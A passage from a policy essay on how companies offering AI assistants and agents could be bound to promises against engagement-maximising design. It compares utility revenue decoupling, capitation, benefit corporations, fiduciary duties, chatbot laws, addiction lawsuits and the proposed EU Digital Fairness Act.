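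A user might well endorse relying on an AI agent, as people endorse having an accountant. But she gets none of the usual warning signs, such as realizing she has scrolled for three hours, so the agent can become indispensable without her noticing.

When OpenAI launched Dots, it didn't count their work towards subscribers' usage limits for the first month, and it said it would announce the terms later. On the same day it introduced a $500-a-month plan with the largest allowance of its Pro plans. Free trials and larger plans are ordinary business, but the first month let people form habits before they knew the price. At the end of October OpenAI began letting dots text their owners, and it says a dot will also text "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". A text about a cancelled flight is what an agent is for, but unprompted messages can also bring back a user who had stopped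 thinking about the agent.

The conflict is more serious when an assistant can spend money, as Dots can through the accounts that people connect to them. An assistant that buys too readily can spend a user's savings while she is asleep, which is worse than wasting an hour of her evening. OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers covers what the chatbot writes, but a user of an agent would also want to know whether any payment influences which shop it buys from. The same question applies to Meta, which depends on advertising revenue.

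To show good faith, a company would have to report different numbers for agents than for chatbots, because minutes of use and message counts are almost useless for judging agents. It could publish how often people reverse their agent's actions, what share of the agent's unprompted messages they later call worthwhile, and how long customers take to move their records and instructions to a competitor.

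## What can hold a company to this aim for years?

A company can sincerely promise to help people use its product less and still break the promise five years later. Suppose a tutoring company decides not to send reminders to pupils who have stopped opening its app, although reminders would add 3% to its subscribers each year. While subscriptions are growing by 40% a year, nobody misses the extra 3%. Once growth slows to 2%, reminders would more than double it. Investors start asking about them, and by then the managers who made the promise may have left. Google's founders warned about ad-funded search in 1998, but by 2019 the company's managers were pressing the search team for more queries.

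Economists call this a commitment problem. Coase's monopolist faced it when promising not to cut prices. Such a promise gets harder to keep after people have relied on it, and people who foresee this have less reason to believe it. A lasting promise therefore needs either a form of payment that removes the temptation to break it or someone outside the company who can penalize the company for breaking it.

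### Paying utilities to sell less

American energy regulators have worked on this problem for decades. Under ordinary regulation, a utility earns more by selling more energy, even where public policy is to save it (Regulatory Assistance Project, 2016).

Suppose a regulator allows an electricity company $100 million a year for its lines, its staff and a return to its investors, and expects it to sell a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). The price is then 10 cents per kWh, with fuel billed separately. If customers insulate their homes and sales fall 3%, the company collects $97 million. Its lines and staff cost much the same as before, so nearly all of the missing $3 million comes out of profit. If the company had expected a profit of $10 million, it would lose almost 30% of it.

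*Revenue decoupling* breaks this link. The regulator lets the company recover the missing $3 million through a surcharge on later bills, about 0.3 cents per kWh when spread over 970 GWh. If sales rise 3% instead, the company has to give $3 million back, so it ends up with $100 million either way. By 2016, 30 states had at least one electricity or gas utility with some form of decoupling.

Decoupling's effect on energy use is hard to isolate, because states that adopt it tend to adopt other measures too. California is usually cited as the success. All its investor-owned utilities have decoupling, and *Utility Business Model*, by the American energy-efficiency research group ACEEE, notes that the state also pays them for meeting savings targets. Electricity use per person there has stayed roughly flat since the 1970s while rising in the rest of the country. But the economist Arik Levinson found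 in 2013 that about 90% of the apparent savings in homes came from differences in climate, income effects and household make-up, so policy of any kind can explain little of them.

*Revenue Decoupling*, by the energy research organisation RMI, concludes that decoupling makes utilities less averse to saving energy but is unlikely to override their other incentives by itself. One of these is the incentive to build, because utilities earn a return on what they invest in plants and power lines. ACEEE points out that efficiency that makes a new plant unnecessary also removes a chance to earn that return. In the customer-value formula, decoupling cancels the loss from a success but leaves B, the gain from one, at zero. ACEEE therefore recommends combining decoupling with savings targets and a payment for meeting them.

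Customers' main objection is to the surcharge. A household that goes on using 10,000 kWh a year pays $1,031 instead of $1,000. One that cuts its use by a tenth pays $928, so saving energy is still worthwhile, but a tenant who can't insulate her flat pays more because her neighbours insulated theirs. The surcharge also applies when sales fall for reasons unrelated to saving energy. Graniere and Cooley (1994), in a report for state regulators' research institute, observed that decoupling restores a utility's revenue whatever caused it to change. In Maine, for example, Central Maine Power built up about $52 million in charges for customers to pay later during a recession. Very little of that was due to conservation, and the state ended the scheme in 1993.

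Guaranteed revenue may also make managers careless about costs. Decoupling limits this danger because it doesn't fix profit, so the company keeps whatever it saves until the regulator next reviews its costs. Frequent reviews weaken the incentive to save. Some critics want regulators to cut investors' returns in exchange for the lower risk. NRDC has long campaigned for decoupling, and its *Making Energy Efficiency Work for Utilities* cites an ACEEE study that found no support for such cuts. However, the same study found that these policies do appear to protect investors.

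Decoupling works because the utility is a monopoly and its customers can't avoid the surcharge. Nobody sets an allowed revenue for a treatment app, and if the app raised its price whenever people used it less, customers would go elsewhere. A large buyer could do something similar through a contract that pays a fixed sum for everybody in a group, whether or not they use the product.

### A fixed sum per patient

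Health care has long used such payments. Under *capitation*, a clinic receives a fixed yearly sum for each registered patient, so it bears the cost of every treatment and profits most from healthy patients.

A fixed payment rewards a company for ending a patient's need, but it also rewards neglect, which is often cheaper. Suppose a clinic gets a fixed $600 a year for a woman with back pain, and her appointments cost it $500 a year. An $800 course of physiotherapy would end the pain. If she stays for three years, the clinic spends $800 by curing her and $1,500 by continuing as before. If she changes insurers after one year, curing her costs $300 more than it saves. In both cases, the clinic would spend even less if it made appointments so hard to get that her care cost only $100 a year.

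The best evidence on the size of this danger is still an experiment that the RAND Corporation ran in Seattle in the late 1970s. Researchers randomly assigned people either to a health plan that received a fixed sum per member or to free care from doctors who charged for each service. Willard Manning and colleagues reported in 1984 that the prepaid plan's members had about 40% fewer hospital admissions and cost about 25% less to treat. Most people's health was about the same under both arrangements, but the patients least able to push for care did worse under the prepaid plan. John Ware and colleagues found in 1986 that people in that plan who were both poor and ill at the start spent more days in bed and had more serious symptoms than similar people who received free care.

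Payers can limit neglect by paying more for sicker patients, adding a payment for results and letting patients switch clinics. Being able to switch also matters for AI assistants. A flat subscription is a kind of capitation, but a student who gets curt, useless answers can cancel it. If her university buys the assistant for all 20,000 students at a fixed price, she can only complain, and the university may not notice that the answers have got worse.

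### Charters and trusts

Some founders try to protect a promise by forming a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, a PBC's directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Users can't sue over that balance. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. PBC status therefore protects directors who want to give up some revenue, but does very little to force any director to do so.

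The online marketplace Etsy chose not to adopt this form. It had held a certificate for responsible business since 2012 and went public in 2015. After the shares did poorly, an activist investor demanded changes, and in 2017 the board replaced the chief executive and cut more than a fifth of the staff. Etsy gave up its certificate, which it could have kept only by becoming a PBC.

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, had no outside shareholders when it ran a 2011 advertisement headed "Don't Buy This Jacket", which asked customers to buy less. In 2022 its founder's family put all the voting shares into a trust set up to protect the company's purpose and gave the other shares to a non-profit, so no investor can now demand faster growth. But customers have no power over the trust, and Patagonia's sales grew strongly after the advertisement. Its ownership has done more to protect the message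 than to reduce how much customers buy.

OpenAI combines a PBC with a controlling non-profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, but changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the company, and they share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (*Built to benefit everyone*). *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions to the two states. The Foundation can hire and remove the company's directors and halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this duty as the most important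 concession.

The attorneys general can enforce these terms, but ChatGPT users can't. OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's office, and it must give advance notice of major changes to its governance, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The terms don't clearly cover how much people use the product. The memo with the goal of 5% more daily users dates from October 2025, the month OpenAI completed its restructuring. An attorney general could object to a model that endangers users, but would struggle to argue that a growth target breaches the terms.

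Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control of OpenAI is "illusory", because it has never imposed its values on the business. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode suggests that a board's legal powers have little effect if the staff side with the managers. The non-profit also holds a large stake in the company, so it has more money for charity when the business grows.

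Anthropic is a PBC too. Since 2023 it has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its seven directors. The Trust could replace directors who pushed Claude towards compulsive use, but it doesn't approve individual products or targets. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce the Trust agreement. Users again have no role. Anthropic's pledge to keep advertising out of Claude is a policy its managers can change.

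Selling shares to the public will test the arrangement. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale, and according to press reports it has prepared to give its founders shares with extra votes. Those votes would help the founders resist investors who wanted more use, but would be equally useful to the founders if they decided to pursue more use themselves.

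### Duties of loyalty

The law already requires some professionals to put their clients first. American investment advisers owe their clients a *duty of loyalty*, which means they must not place their own interests above the client's and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the duty, and clients have only limited rights to sue under the federal statute. Britain went further at the end of 2012 and banned advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommend, which removed the conflict rather than requiring its disclosure.

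Legal duties of loyalty to customers seem to help. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities (a retirement investment) in American states that do and don't impose such a duty on brokers. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. That is about $250 a year on $100,000, which is enough to matter to a saver but isn't a sign that the industry was transformed.

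The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with fiduciary-like duties to the people whose data they hold. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog want a duty of loyalty that would also cover how companies design their products. Such a duty could require an AI assistant to tell a student who asked whether to keep her subscription that she had barely used it for two months. It could also prohibit an AI agent from favouring a shop that paid the agent's developer.

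Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a business that makes its money from users' attention can't serve both groups. Serving two parties is possible, since law firms and fund managers also have owners who want profits, but their clients pay them directly. The objection is therefore much stronger for an assistant funded by advertising than for one that charges its users. A duty to users that left the advertising in place would produce constant disputes over which messages were for the user's benefit.

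Proving disloyalty would be difficult as well. An investment adviser who buys the wrong fund leaves a record of the trade and the fee. A regulator would need the company's experiments and staff targets to show that a chatbot asked an unnecessary question to benefit its developer.

### What the chatbot laws require

California and New York chose narrower rules for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

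California's law took effect in January 2026 and has similar rules on suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so they don't have to wait for the state to act.

Neither law limits engagement itself. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The reminders that remain will probably have little effect. TikTok's prompt, which appeared after one hour, cut teenagers' use by 1.4%. Someone who chats for two and a half hours every night may never see a three-hour reminder.

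### The social media trials

Courts can hold companies liable for product design without a new statute. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

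The appeals could decide how widely such lawsuits can be used. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online companies from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers targeted features the companies built themselves, such as autoplay. If the higher courts accept that distinction, it should apply even more strongly to a chatbot, because the developer's own model writes the messages.

Later cases have led to settlements but no further verdicts on addictive design. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that a school district settled with all the companies. Meta settled with two more teenagers in October. Snap, the last defendant in that trial, settled in November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Thousands of suits remain, and the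 Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said in May that the next school district's trial was set for January 2027. One $6 million award is trivial for Meta, but 3,000 of them would cost $18 billion.

That prospect helps explain why Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on August 26, 2026. Under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalised. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal the same day, which gives the limits the force of a court order.

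About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations, which would also lower the daily limit to one hour. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that restricted teenagers move to another app. The argument is self-serving, but it is consistent with Ichihashi and Kim's finding that a limit changes companies' incentives only when it applies widely.

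Meta can afford the deal. Even the full amount, spread over ten years, is less than 1% a year of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Newsday, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and its shares rose about 1% on the day. An independent auditor will have access to internal data and can report concerns to the states, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding and its reports will apparently stay confidential. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms don't address infinite scroll.

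Still, a two-hour limit that a teenager can't switch off is far stricter than anything Meta would likely have adopted on its own. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers worry the terms would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a legislature passed them as law or a court imposed them by its own order. If they are right, other companies will accept such terms only when they expect a trial to turn out worse.

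### Europe's planned rules

The European Commission proposed a more general approach, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. It would apply across the EU and add nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is not yet law because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

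The Act would require an off switch for addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly seven times the yearly cost of its American settlement.

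ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. But a consumer law doesn't need a medical diagnosis. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people chose to limit their own use, and many gave up money to keep the limits, which is evidence of a problem whether or not it is called addiction. ITIF's objection about definitions is stronger, because a regulator looking only at hours of use couldn't distinguish a compulsive feed from an absorbing novel.

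Other critics think the proposal asks too little of companies. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new prohibitions and cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. But she objects that users would still have to do much of the work of protecting themselves. Evidence from gym memberships supports her, since few members used their right to pause. A switch that is off by default would probably help more people than one they have to find. The proposal also covers AI agents that act for consumers, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect people well there.

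### Promises that outsiders can check

A company can also bind itself by making specific public claims, because American regulators can already punish businesses for deceiving customers, as they did with BloomTech. Meta faces a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico because jurors decided that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. The penalty is larger than Meta's whole settlement over teenagers' use. A judge imposed it in October 2026, and Meta plans to appeal, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI's statement that it does not optimise for time spent is precise enough for a regulator to test against internal documents. The phrase "healthy engagement" is too vague to test that way, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it.

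Large customers can write specific disclosure requirements into their contracts. Suppose a group of schools pays a company $1 million a year for a writing tutor. The contract could require the company to publish, every term, how well pupils write unaided, how many have stopped using the tutor, and which measures determine its managers' bonuses. An auditor chosen by the schools would check the figures, and the company would refund $200,000 if they were false or missing. The refund penalizes concealment, whereas a results contract would reward better essays. Parents and rivals could read the published figures too. An individual subscriber lacks this bargaining power, so she depends on buyers like these or on the law.

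The auditor needs both independence and the right to publish. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. The Meta settlement avoids this by having the states and the company agree on the auditor, but the auditor's reports are confidential, so parents can't act on them.

*Data portability*, the ability to take one's records to a competitor, makes it easier to leave. European law already lets people get a machine-readable copy of the data they have given a company, but that right may not cover what an assistant has inferred about them. A translator whose assistant has spent a year learning her clients' habits would want to take what it has learned, along with the instructions and permissions she has built up.

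Easier switching also makes a promise easier to keep, because a company that can't hold on to dissatisfied customers gives up less by helping them succeed. But portability brings privacy risks, since a careless competitor could end up with a person's medical conversations.

The structures compare as follows.

| Structure | What it rewards or requires | Who can enforce it | What breaking it costs | Record so far |
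|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue decoupling | Same income whatever the sales | Energy regulator | Lower allowed revenue | Less resistance to saving; weak without targets |
| Fixed payment per patient | Low spending, through cure or neglect | Payer, and patients who can switch | Lost contracts | Lower costs; poor, ill patients did worse |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors weigh a public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Usually nothing | Etsy declined to become one |
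| Controlling trust or non-profit | Mission guides some decisions | Trustees; attorneys general for OpenAI | Directors' seats, court action | OpenAI's board reversed itself in five days |
| Duty of loyalty | Client's interests come first | Regulator, sometimes the client | Penalties, damages | Modest gains for annuity buyers |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Reminders and suicide procedures | New York's attorney general; harmed users in California | Up to $15,000 a day; $1,000 or more per violation | Too new to judge |
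| Addiction lawsuits | Safer design, limits for teenagers | Injured users, states, courts | $6 million in one case; up to $17.1 billion in a settlement | Verdict under appeal |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Off switch for addictive features | Consumer authorities | Up to 6% of turnover | Proposal only |
| Published measures, audits, portability | Honest reporting, easy exit | Large buyers; regulators if claims are false | Refunds, penalties, lost customers | Rarely tried for this purpose |
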